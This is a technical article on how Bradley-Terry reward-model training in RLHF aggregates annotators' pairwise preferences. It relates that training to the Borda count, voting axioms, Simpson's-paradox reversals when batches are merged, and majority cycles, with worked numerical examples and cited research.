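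The majority for A is tiny here, but the same thing can happen with a larger one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority ranks blue first, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, with 2 for green. Solving the equations for this case puts red 0.31 points ahead of blue, which implies that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when in fact 40% do.

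Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from the reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a language model should return blue. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's appeal as breadth, because it favours responses that do well against many alternatives over responses with a narrow majority behind them. They also give the usual complaint that it can reward blandness. The breadth explanation fits the running example, where B has more first places than A (39 to 33) and fewer last places (25 to 31).

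### Cycles leave the scores exactly where they were

The three differences in the table are equal, and they run in a circle: five extra votes for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Some such leftover is unavoidable. Any set of win shares with a finite fit splits into

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j) + e_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij} = 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

provided that the design is balanced, meaning that every pair is compared equally often. The second equation is the first-order condition again. What the model fails to explain adds nothing to any response's total, so it is purely cyclic.

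This determines where the Bradley-Terry rewards fall in Saari's cube. The outcomes that the formula can reproduce form a curved surface through the centre. Like the Borda count, Bradley-Terry training moves the annotators' outcome parallel to the cyclic axis, but it stops at the curved surface rather than at the flat transitivity plane, where the Borda count stops. The two stopping points are close in this example. Saari's split assigns exactly 5 votes per pair to the cycle (a margin of 10), and Bradley-Terry assigns 5.02.

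The loss itself shows how completely the cycle disappears. If $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that $i$ wins and $m_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ and $j$ meet, the total loss rearranges to

$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\log\left(e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}\right) - \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

The annotators' choices affect the loss only through the totals $w_i$. Adding a cycle changes none of these totals, so it doesn't change the loss for any set of scores or which scores minimize it.

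Suppose that in a different group of 114 annotators, 44 rank the responses ABC, 28 rank them CAB and 42 rank them BCA. A now beats B by 72 to 42, B beats C by 86 to 28, and C beats A by 70 to 44. The majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. But A still has 72 + 44 = 116 wins, B has 42 + 86 = 128 and C has 28 + 70 = 98. The rewards are therefore exactly the same as before (0.024, 0.165 and −0.189 after rounding). The final training loss is also the same, so a developer who watched only the loss could not tell that the second group's preferences were cyclic.

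Only the logistic formula has this invariance. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* gives a converse argument from Bühlmann and Huber (1963). Suppose that comparisons are independent given the strengths, and that total wins contain all the information about those strengths. Reversing a cycle of three results doesn't change the totals, so it can't change the likelihood, and the log-odds around the cycle must therefore sum to zero. Only Bradley-Terry meets this requirement. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes that annotators' errors are normally distributed, usually gives very similar scores, but its fit weights each pair's discrepancy by an amount that depends on the score gap, so a cycle no longer cancels exactly.

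Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, among all tables of win shares with the same totals, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Fitting the model therefore assumes as little as possible about individual matchups beyond what the totals require, and discards any other information about them.

HodgeRank, the least-squares method of Jiang and colleagues, matches Bradley-Terry training when it is applied to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly. Otherwise the two methods can pick different winners, because five extra votes change the log-odds much more when a comparison is already lopsided than when it is close. Shifting the same number of votes in each comparison around a cycle can therefore change the log-odds by unequal amounts.

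If 100 annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 80 to 20, and B to C by 95 to 5, then A has 140 wins, B has 135 and C has 25, so Bradley-Terry training puts A first. The log-odds of the three comparisons are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. An equally weighted least-squares fit to these log-odds gives A a score of (0.41 + 1.39)/3 = 0.60 and B a score of (2.94 − 0.41)/3 = 0.85. This fit puts B first because B's near-unanimous win over C has such large log-odds, even though A has more total wins and wins both of its direct comparisons.

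### From the reward to the trained model

For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The usual objective, which weighs reward against drift from the starting model, is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to the same constant, since the probabilities must add up to one, gives $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \text{constant}$, and therefore

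$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{\beta r(z)}}.$$

The exponential turns differences between rewards into ratios between probabilities. If the starting model is equally likely to give A, B or C, the ideal trained model gives them these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 38.9% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 78.6% | 2.3% |
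| 50 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

At $\beta = 1$ the outcome looks like a mild compromise. At $\beta = 50$ the model almost never gives A, even though 58 of the 114 annotators prefer it to B. As $\beta$ increases, A's share first rises slightly, because its reward is above average, and then falls sharply as B comes to dominate.

The final probabilities still depend on the starting model. If it gives A 99 times as often as B, the two become equally likely only at $\beta = \log(99)/0.141$, or about 32. The theorem determines the relative change. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the response with the higher Borda score has its probability multiplied by the larger factor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this mixture of Borda ranking and starting model unsatisfying, because a strong penalty pulls the model back towards a starting point that nobody chose for its values.

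### Where the conditions fail

Actual reward-model training breaks all four conditions to some degree.

| Condition | In practice | Consequence |
|:---|:---|:---|
| A free score for each response | One network scores all text, so changing one reward changes others | Swapping two responses' votes may not swap their scores |
| Exact win shares | Most pairs have one label or none | Chance can reorder close responses |
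| One distribution of opponents | Some pairs come up more often than others | The ranking depends on which pairs developers collect |
| A finite minimum | Annotators are sometimes unanimous | The size of the gap depends on the penalty or on when training stops |

Chance can change the ranking even in the running example. Suppose that each of the 342 picks came from a different annotator, with the same underlying win shares. Each pair would supply about 114 × ¼ = 28.5 units of statistical information, and the standard error of a score difference would be $\sqrt{2/(3 \times 28.5)}$, or 0.153, which is larger than B's lead of 0.141. A would rank above B in roughly 18% of such datasets, even though B has the higher true Borda score.

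In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study the noise from limited votes on leaderboards that rank whole language models by users' votes. On Arena, the best-known of these, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. When other researchers entered two identical copies of a model, one finished several places above the other. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain from entering copies even when all voters share the same preferences, since each copy is another chance to rank high by luck. This advantage would vanish with unlimited votes, but near-duplicates would still affect a Borda ranking when people disagree, because they change the mix of opponents over which each model's score is averaged.

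Developers can also deliberately train in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and would put A first.

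## The axioms that define scoring rules, tested on Bradley-Terry

In the running example, training on every vote puts B first, while training on majority labels puts A first. Social choice theorists compare such procedures using axioms, which are conditions that a rule should meet for every possible profile. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of these axioms. In a balanced design, Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by Borda score, so this training method satisfies and violates the same axioms as Borda.

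### Five axioms and the rules they single out

- Anonymity: the outcome depends on how many annotators hold each ranking, not on who they are. If an ABC annotator and a CAB annotator swap rankings, nothing changes.
- Reinforcement: if two groups separately rank A above B, the merged group does too, and the same holds if one of the groups has them level. If March's annotators and April's both put A above B, pooling them cannot put B above A.
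- Continuity: if a group ranks A above B, enough copies of that group outweigh any other fixed group. A rule that uses plurality only to break Borda ties fails, because one annotator who prefers B could then outweigh a million whose Borda totals are level.
- Cancellation: if every direct comparison is a tie, so is the overall result. Saari's 16 voters, who split 8 to 8 on every pair, must leave A, B and C level, but plurality puts A first.
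- Faithfulness: when there is only one annotator, that annotator's favourite wins. If the only ranking is BAC, B must win, whereas an upside-down Borda count would pick C.

J. H. Smith in 1973 and H. Peyton Young in 1975 proved that a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity exactly when it is a scoring rule, also called a positional rule. Smith's theorem covers rules that rank the alternatives, while Young's covers rules that choose winners.

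These theorems rely mainly on reinforcement. Each group's profile can be written as a vector of counts. For any two responses A and B, adding two profiles that put A ahead gives another profile that puts A ahead, and so does doubling or tripling one of them. The profiles with A ahead therefore form a cone, as do those with B ahead. The two cones don't overlap, so a flat surface through the origin separates them.

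A flat surface corresponds to a linear equation with one fixed weight for each ranking, so each annotator's ranking adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B, however the others rank the responses. Neutrality makes that amount depend only on where the annotator places A and B. Because the leads must fit together into a ranking of all the responses, the amount is the points for A's place minus the points for B's. Continuity rules out using a second set of points to break ties, which are the cases on the surface.

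Young had already shown in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and faithfulness. Cancellation restricts the rule to pairwise tallies. Together with neutrality and reinforcement, it leaves only the Borda count, its reverse and a rule that always declares a tie. Faithfulness rules out the last two.

These theorems start from complete rankings, but annotators usually compare two responses at a time, and their choices may be inconsistent. In 1981 Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein characterised the Borda ranking for voters who may choose either alternative in each pair, even if their choices form a cycle. An annotator with cyclic choices may have no favourite, so they replaced faithfulness with a monotonicity condition. In this setting, a response's Borda total is the number of comparisons it wins.

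In this setting, cycles cancel for the same reason as Saari's Condorcet part. If one annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a neutral rule must rank all three equally. By reinforcement, adding this annotator to any group leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

Nitzan and Rubinstein still assume that every voter judges every pair, which few preference datasets come close to. A weaker kind of balance may not be enough. *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking* (Csató, 2014) adapts a related characterisation to data with equally many comparisons for every pair, and shows that it no longer holds when the alternatives only have the same total number of comparisons each.

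### What a balanced design guarantees

Bradley-Terry training satisfies reinforcement if each batch of annotation covers every pair equally often. It then ranks the responses by their total wins, and merging batches adds the totals. If A has more wins than B in both batches, it has more in the merged data, even if one batch is much larger.

The other four axioms hold too. The loss adds up choices regardless of who made them, an even split on every pair gives every response the same reward, and enough copies of one batch of comparisons outweigh any other batch. A single annotator who ranks B first, A second and C third gives B two wins, A one and C none, and with a penalty on large scores, the rewards follow that order.

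The guarantee of reinforcement depends on the logistic formula. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, sampled pairs of datasets with three alternatives and the same number of comparisons for each pair of alternatives. When they fitted the Thurstone-Mosteller model, merging the two datasets overturned an agreed order in about 1.5% of cases, whereas with Bradley-Terry the figure would be zero.

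Balance does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the majority ranking whenever one exists. In the running example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the reward ranking is B, A, C. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often the two rankings differ by sampling win shares uniformly from all those that produce the majority ranking A, B, C. Bradley-Terry rewards gave a different ranking in 16.6% of the samples, and Thurstone-Mosteller scores did so in 17.8%.

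The Bradley-Terry figure can be calculated exactly for a balanced design. Suppose A's win share exceeds one half by $a$ against B and by $b$ against C, and B's win share exceeds one half by $c$ against C. The Borda score puts A above B when $2a + b > c$, and B above C when $2c + b > a$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, each inequality fails with probability 1/12. They cannot both fail, so the reward ranking differs from the majority ranking with probability 1/6.

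In Noothigattu and colleagues' printed counterexample, A beats B 3 to 2, A beats C 3 to 2, and B beats C 10 to 1. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that such results depend on unequal numbers of comparisons. The printed example does, but the 114 annotators produce the same failure with 114 votes on every pair. Ge and colleagues' proof covers rewards that must be linear in features of the responses, and under that restriction Pareto optimality can also fail.

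The overruled majority can be larger than the 60% who ranked blue first in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour example. With $n$ responses, the limit is $(n-1)/n$, which is two thirds for three responses and 90% for ten. In the limiting case, the majority ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last.

No other scoring rule would fix this because, as Noothigattu and colleagues note, none satisfies pairwise majority consistency. By the Smith and Young theorems, any rule that satisfies reinforcement and the milder axioms is a scoring rule, so it will sometimes overrule a majority.

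### Merging batches of unequal comparisons

Bradley-Terry training can also violate reinforcement when the design is unbalanced. Suppose two groups of annotators each compare response x with z and response y with z, but never x with y. When a response has only one opponent, the fitted score gap between the two equals the log-odds of the response's win share.

| Data | x beats z | y beats z | x's lead over y |
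|:---|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Group 1 | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 0.81 |
| Group 2 | 20 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 0.81 |
| Merged | 29 of 110 | 81 of 110 | −2.05 |

In group 1, x leads z by log 9 and y leads z by log 4, so x leads y by 0.81 points. In group 2, x trails z by log 4 and y trails z by log 9, so x again leads y by 0.81 points. After the two groups are merged, y leads x by 2.05 points, and the model predicts that y would beat x 89% of the time.

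This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) makes the same connection for sports rankings, where one player can rank above another in both halves of a season but below them over the whole season. Here, group 1 tends to dislike z and group 2 tends to like it. Group 2 supplied 100 of the 110 comparisons for x and group 1 supplied 100 of the 110 for y, so the merged rewards mostly reflect which group judged which response.

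The counts are consistent with every annotator preferring x to y. Group 1's counts fit a population in which 80% rank xyz, 10% xzy and 10% zxy, and group 2's fit one in which the same rankings have shares of 10%, 10% and 80%. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a form of Pareto optimality for Bradley-Terry and similar models, but it requires the preferred response to have more recorded wins and fewer recorded losses against every other response. It doesn't apply here because y has 81 wins over z and x has only 29.

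Annotation batches can easily differ in both respects, for example if a developer hires new annotators just as a new version of the language model starts supplying the responses. Fitting each batch separately before pooling would reveal a reversal like this one, if the developer recorded which batch each comparison came from. Reweighting the comparisons so that both groups count equally for each pair would remove the reversal. The win shares against z would then be 55% for x and 45% for y, and x would lead by 0.40.

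Using the same incomplete set of pairs in every batch is not enough. Suppose annotators compare four responses only in a chain: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. Each batch has 100 comparisons of each of these pairs.

| Data | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 3 beats 4 | 1's lead over 4 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Batch 1 | 99 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Batch 2 | 10 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
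| Merged | 109 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 20 of 200 | −1.84 |

The lead is the sum of the log-odds along the chain, so in each batch one near-unanimous link outweighs two links of 10%. Merging averages the win shares, not the log-odds, so the near-unanimous results lose most of their effect on the lead. By contrast, *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) shows that least squares applied to margins preserves an order the datasets agree on whenever the merged datasets have the same comparison structure.

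### Why no better rating method removes the problem

Only one of the six methods that Csató compares there satisfies reinforcement without any restriction on the design. It ranks responses by wins minus losses and doesn't adjust for the strength of their opponents or the number of comparisons. In group 1, it puts y ahead of x by 60 to 8, mostly because annotators compared y ten times as often.

A method that accounts for the strength of opponents cannot satisfy reinforcement, which requires that merging two datasets preserve any order they agree on. Csató proves this in his impossibility paper for self-consistent methods, even when every player has the same number of matches. A method is self-consistent if a player with results at least as good as another's, against opponents at least as strong, never ranks lower, and ranks higher if its results are strictly better or its opponents strictly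 stronger. The method's own scores determine the strength of opponents.

His proof uses four players. In the first dataset, player 1 ties with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. In the second, 1 and 2 each lose to 3 and tie with 4. In each dataset alone, 1 and 2 rank equally. In the merged data, 3 ranks above 4, so 2's tie with 3 in the first dataset counts for more than 1's tie with 4, and 2 must rank above 1.

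Bradley-Terry training is self-consistent because its predicted win totals match the actual ones. If a response with the better record against the stronger opponents had a lower reward than its rival, the model would predict fewer wins for it, contrary to the data. Csató's theorem then implies that Bradley-Terry training must sometimes reverse an agreed order.

Scoring each batch separately and averaging the results would preserve agreed orders, but Csató shows that this can ignore differences in opponents' strength. Suppose player 1 beats player 4 in one round, and in the next round 1 ties with 2 while 3 ties with 4. Player 2 has tied with a stronger opponent than player 3 has, but any anonymous and neutral method that scores the rounds separately must give players 2 and 3 the same score.

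Violating reinforcement is thus a poor reason to reject Bradley-Terry in favour of another rating method. *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) tested several methods on general tournaments, in which some pairs may never meet, and found Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood among the best performers. Csató counts 14 properties in the study and reports its finding that most of the methods fail to preserve an agreed order.

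Noothigattu and colleagues even defend one such reversal as sensible. In each of their two datasets, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4. In the first, *c* also beats *b* by 100 to 1, and in the second, *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1. On the merged data, Bradley-Terry puts *c* ahead of *a* by 3.90 points. This is reasonable if all the annotators are estimating one shared quality, because 202 indirect comparisons outweigh 20 direct ones. It is harder to defend if the two groups want different things, because the model predicts that *c* would beat *a* 98% of the time, although each group chose *c* in only 40% of direct comparisons.

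The main positive result, monotonicity, holds in every design where the best-fitting scores are finite and unique. Adding a choice of A over B never lowers A or raises B relative to any other response. A truthful choice between two responses therefore can't lower the rank of the one the annotator prefers, although it may change the order of other responses.

### When each pair has a single label

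Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works so well in practice, even though it can overrule majorities, because developers rarely pay for more than one label per comparison. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles, even when they all come from one person. They prove that, under this assumption, Bradley-Terry training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always gives a Condorcet winner the highest reward.

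This follows from the win totals. If the labels on $n$ responses form a ranking, the top response has $n-1$ wins, the next has $n-2$, and so on down to zero. A response that wins all its comparisons has $n-1$ wins, and every other response has fewer because it has lost at least once.

The "majority" on a pair in this theorem is the choice of the one annotator who labeled it. If developers pick a different annotator at random for each of the three pairs in the running example, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 31%, A with probability 26% and C with probability 18%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Training satisfies pairwise majority consistency in all of these datasets, yet it ranks B first more often than A, the Condorcet winner among all 114 annotators.

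If one randomly chosen annotator labels all three pairs, training reproduces that person's ranking. C then comes first most often, with probability 42/114, or 37%. Having one annotator label all the pairs is close to how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT.

Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF follows the majority of annotators. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network combines labels from similar prompts. Even when each dataset has only one label per pair, merging datasets can again produce a reward ranking that contradicts the majority. The 114 annotators' choices amount to 114 such datasets. Each dataset alone gives a reward ranking that matches its labels, but together they rank B above A, even though most annotators prefer A.

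Under the single-label assumption, Bradley-Terry can violate Pareto optimality if the axiom requires a response to score higher than another whenever every label comparing the two favours it. If the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, all three responses get the same reward, even though the only label comparing A and B favours A.

When developers have several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label. Ranking by majority wins is known as the Copeland rule. They prove that this rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency when every annotator has a complete ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes such axioms on linear rewards as constraints in a linear program, but a reward that meets the constraints may not exist.

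Training on majority labels violates reinforcement. Suppose the running example gains nine annotators: three who rank ACB, three who rank CBA and three who rank BAC. On their own, these nine form a majority cycle, and all three alternatives tie under the Copeland rule. In the merged group, B beats A by 62 to 61 and C by 75 to 48. Training on majority labels now puts B first, although the original 114 annotators put A above B and the nine newcomers tied them.

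The table gives the results for ordinary Bradley-Terry training when each response can have any score. The unbalanced column covers only cases where the comparisons link all the responses.

| Axiom | Equal comparisons for every pair | Unequal comparisons | One label for every pair |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Anonymity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Reinforcement | Holds | Can fail | Holds, but the merged data have several labels per pair |
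| Continuity | Holds | Holds if the best scores are finite | Holds |
| Cancellation | Holds | Holds | Does not arise, since one label cannot be a tie |
| Faithfulness | Holds | Holds for compared pairs if the penalty is weak | Holds if one annotator gives all the labels |
| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds if the best scores are finite | Holds |
| Pareto optimality | Holds if the same annotators judge every pair | Can fail | Can fail |
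| Pairwise majority consistency | Can fail | Can fail | Holds for the collected labels, not for the population |

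## Majority cycles and what a single score does with them

Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majority preferences form a ranking. If they form a cycle, any set of scores contradicts at least one majority. When every pair of responses is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training orders the responses by total wins, whether or not there is a cycle.

### Where cycles come from

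A majority cycle appears when equal numbers of annotators rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, because two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Every annotator is consistent, but no annotator belongs to all three majorities.

Consistent annotators cannot produce a stronger cycle than this, because each one's ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities. If the same large group judged every pair and each majority was 75%, some members must have had inconsistent preferences.

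A single judge can be inconsistent for much the same reason that a group can, with criteria taking the place of voters. A judge might prefer whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria. If three responses rank ABC for accuracy, BCA for clarity and CAB for tone, that judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Cycles can also arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and a coin toss decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A judge who chooses at random will therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, which is a useful baseline for measured rates.

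A developer can separate these sources by collecting more labels. Cycles due to chance tend to disappear as labels accumulate, unless the responses are tied. Careless mistakes don't create lasting cycles. If annotators pick the wrong response 10% of the time on every pair, each win share moves towards one half but never crosses it. If a cycle persists, asking each annotator to judge all three pairs several times will show whether individuals are inconsistent or only disagree with one another.

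### A cycle that no scores can fit

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the cycle with win shares of 2/3 as their opening example. A share of 2/3 means odds of two to one, so an exact fit would need A to lead B by $\log 2$, B to lead C by $\log 2$ and C to lead A by $\log 2$. These leads add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

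$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

so no set of scores fits.

In a balanced design, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. All three have the same total, so the best Bradley-Terry rewards are equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair. The loss per comparison is then $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that could predict each pair separately would get down to

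$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.637.$$

The difference, about 0.057 nats per comparison, is the excess loss caused by the cycle. If annotators were split evenly on every pair, the final loss would also be 0.693, but no model could do better.

When the rewards are equal, the factor $e^{\beta r}$ is the same for every response, so the trained model gives A, B and C as often as the starting model did, however strong the optimisation.

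This result depends on an exact tie. If 38 of the 114 annotators hold each of the three rankings and one annotator then switches from BCA to BAC, A has 115 wins, B has 114 and C has 113. The rewards are then about 0.012 for A, 0 for B and −0.012 for C. If the starting model gives all three equally often and $\beta = 50$, the trained model gives A 54% of the time and C only 17%, although 75 of the 114 annotators prefer C to A.

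### When a cyclic component changes the majorities

The cyclic component of the margins can be large without creating a majority cycle. In the running example, it accounts for a third of the squared size of the margins, but the majorities still form the ranking A, B, C. Saari gives the exact conditions under which this component changes the majority ranking and those under which it produces a cycle.

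His conditions are easiest to apply as a comparison of margins. With the responses in Borda order, first place leads second by $g$ in the transitive component and second leads third by $h$, so first leads third by $g + h$. The cyclic component shifts every margin by the same amount $c$, and its effect depends on the direction of the cycle.

| Direction of the cyclic component | Size | Majorities |
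|:---|:---|:---|
| First over second, second over third, third over first | $c < g + h$ | Same ranking as Borda |
| | $c > g + h$ | Cycle |
| Second over first, third over second, first over third | $c$ below both $g$ and $h$ | Same ranking as Borda |
| | $c$ between $g$ and $h$ | A ranking with one neighbouring pair reversed |
| | $c$ above both $g$ and $h$ | Cycle |

For the 114 annotators, $g = 8$, $h = 12$ and $c = 10$. The cycle runs against the Borda order B, A, C, and $c$ is larger than $g$ but smaller than $h$, so the cycle reverses only B's lead over A. If $g$ had been larger than $h$, a value of $c$ between them would instead have reversed second and third place, and the Borda winner would have been the Condorcet winner.

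The running example is nevertheless close to a cycle. If two of the 25 annotators who rank BAC switched to BCA, C would beat A by 58 to 56. A would still beat B by 58 to 56, and B would still beat C by 72 to 42, so the majorities would form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry rewards for A, B and C would hardly change, going from 0.024, 0.165 and −0.189 to 0, 0.165 and −0.165.

When responses have nearly equal scores, even a tiny cyclic component in the preferences is enough to produce a majority cycle. The number of majority cycles in a dataset therefore depends partly on how many close comparisons it contains, so it is a poor measure of how badly single scores fit the data.

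### What a richer reward model can and cannot fix

A reward model might also score a pair wrongly because its network doesn't distinguish between the responses. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a final layer turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score.

Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into exactly these two parts. Let $p$ be the annotators' win share on a pair, $\tilde p$ the average win share over all pairs with the same embeddings, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the share that the reward model predicts. Then

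$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\right],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities and the averages run over comparisons. The embedding loss, $\mathbb{E}[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)]$, measures the information lost when different responses look the same. The agreement cost, $\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))]$, measures how far the remaining win shares are from anything that single scores can produce.

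In their pure-cycle example, one embedding cannot distinguish A from C. Since A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and C wins one third, their average against B is one half. Every pair then looks like an even split, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses makes the cycle visible. Its embedding loss is zero and its agreement cost is 0.057, so the total loss is the same.

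Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. For three responses drawn at random, let $S$ be the sum of the log-odds round the loop and $\kappa$ the smallest value of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among the three pairs. The agreement cost is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\kappa S^2\right].$$

In the pure cycle, $\kappa = 2/9$ and $S = 3\log 2$. The setup draws responses independently, so a third of comparisons are between a response and itself. Averaged over all comparisons, the bound is 0.012 nats, about a third of the true excess loss of 0.038 nats.

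The bound covers only rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the annotators' actual votes. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best Bradley-Terry rewards can violate it. In the running example, annotators split 58 to 56 on A and B, while the fitted rewards predict 61 to 53 in favour of B. The example also shows that using a single score can reduce agreement with annotators even without a majority cycle, since it has no cycle but an excess loss of about 0.004 nats per comparison.

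Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and three datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot conversations). They embedded each item with a pretrained sentence encoder, grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one score per group. As they made the embedding finer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, which they interpret as a trade-off between distinguishing too few items and exposing too much disagreement.

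That interpretation is doubtful for a fully trained reward model. If a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, as their theory assumes, it can reproduce any reward the coarser one allows, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. When the measured total rises in an experiment, something else must be responsible, such as gradient descent stopping before it reaches the best scores. The rise in agreement cost is better evidence that a larger network won't remove conflicts between annotators.

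### How likely cycles are among random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. They first prove that, without ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a reward, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't find one in the running example.

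Cycles are uncommon with three responses. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random from all possible divisions of a population and found cycles in about 6% of cases. They also proved that, with $n$ responses and three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

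Suppose that three annotators each rank the responses completely at random. For any three responses, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings give a majority cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples whose rankings are independent, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44%. With 300 responses, this lower bound rises to about 99.7%. The expected share of triples that are cyclic stays at about 5.6%, however many responses there are.

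When rankings are completely random, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, annotators share no standards. Liu and colleagues also prove the result for a less extreme case, the Luce model. Each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and annotators rank responses from the top down, choosing each next response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as responses are added. If they range from 1 to 10, for example, the best response beats the worst at most 91% of the time.

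In a Luce population, the share of people who rank $i$ above $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards $\log\lambda_i$, so single scores reproduce the population's win shares exactly, and the population has no majority cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because the annotators are a fixed-size sample of that population, and as the number of responses grows, more of them are nearly tied. If the annotators are meant to represent a wider public, these cycles are sampling noise, and a reward model should average them away. They are an obstacle only if the aim is to follow the majorities of those particular annotators.

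Real preferences may also be more orderly than either model assumes. Most people prefer a relevant answer to gibberish, and such shared judgements rule out many cycles. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that even when people disagree, majorities cannot cycle if the alternatives lie along one scale and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's ideal point. This might be true of annotators who disagree only about how long an answer should be. Cycles become more likely when annotators weigh several qualities differently.

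### Evidence from human preferences

Measurements of how often majority cycles occur among human annotators of chatbot answers are hard to find, largely because the usual way of collecting labels hides cycles. Detecting a majority cycle among three answers requires several labels on each of the three pairs, while many datasets have only one label per pair and don't compare either answer with a third.

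Even a very large dataset may not reveal cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment is counted as preferred to another if it was posted later but had a higher score. This definition makes cycles impossible, because if A was posted later than B, and B later than C, then C can't have been posted later than A. Jahan and colleagues tested the transitivity of language-model judges, but not of the human preferences.

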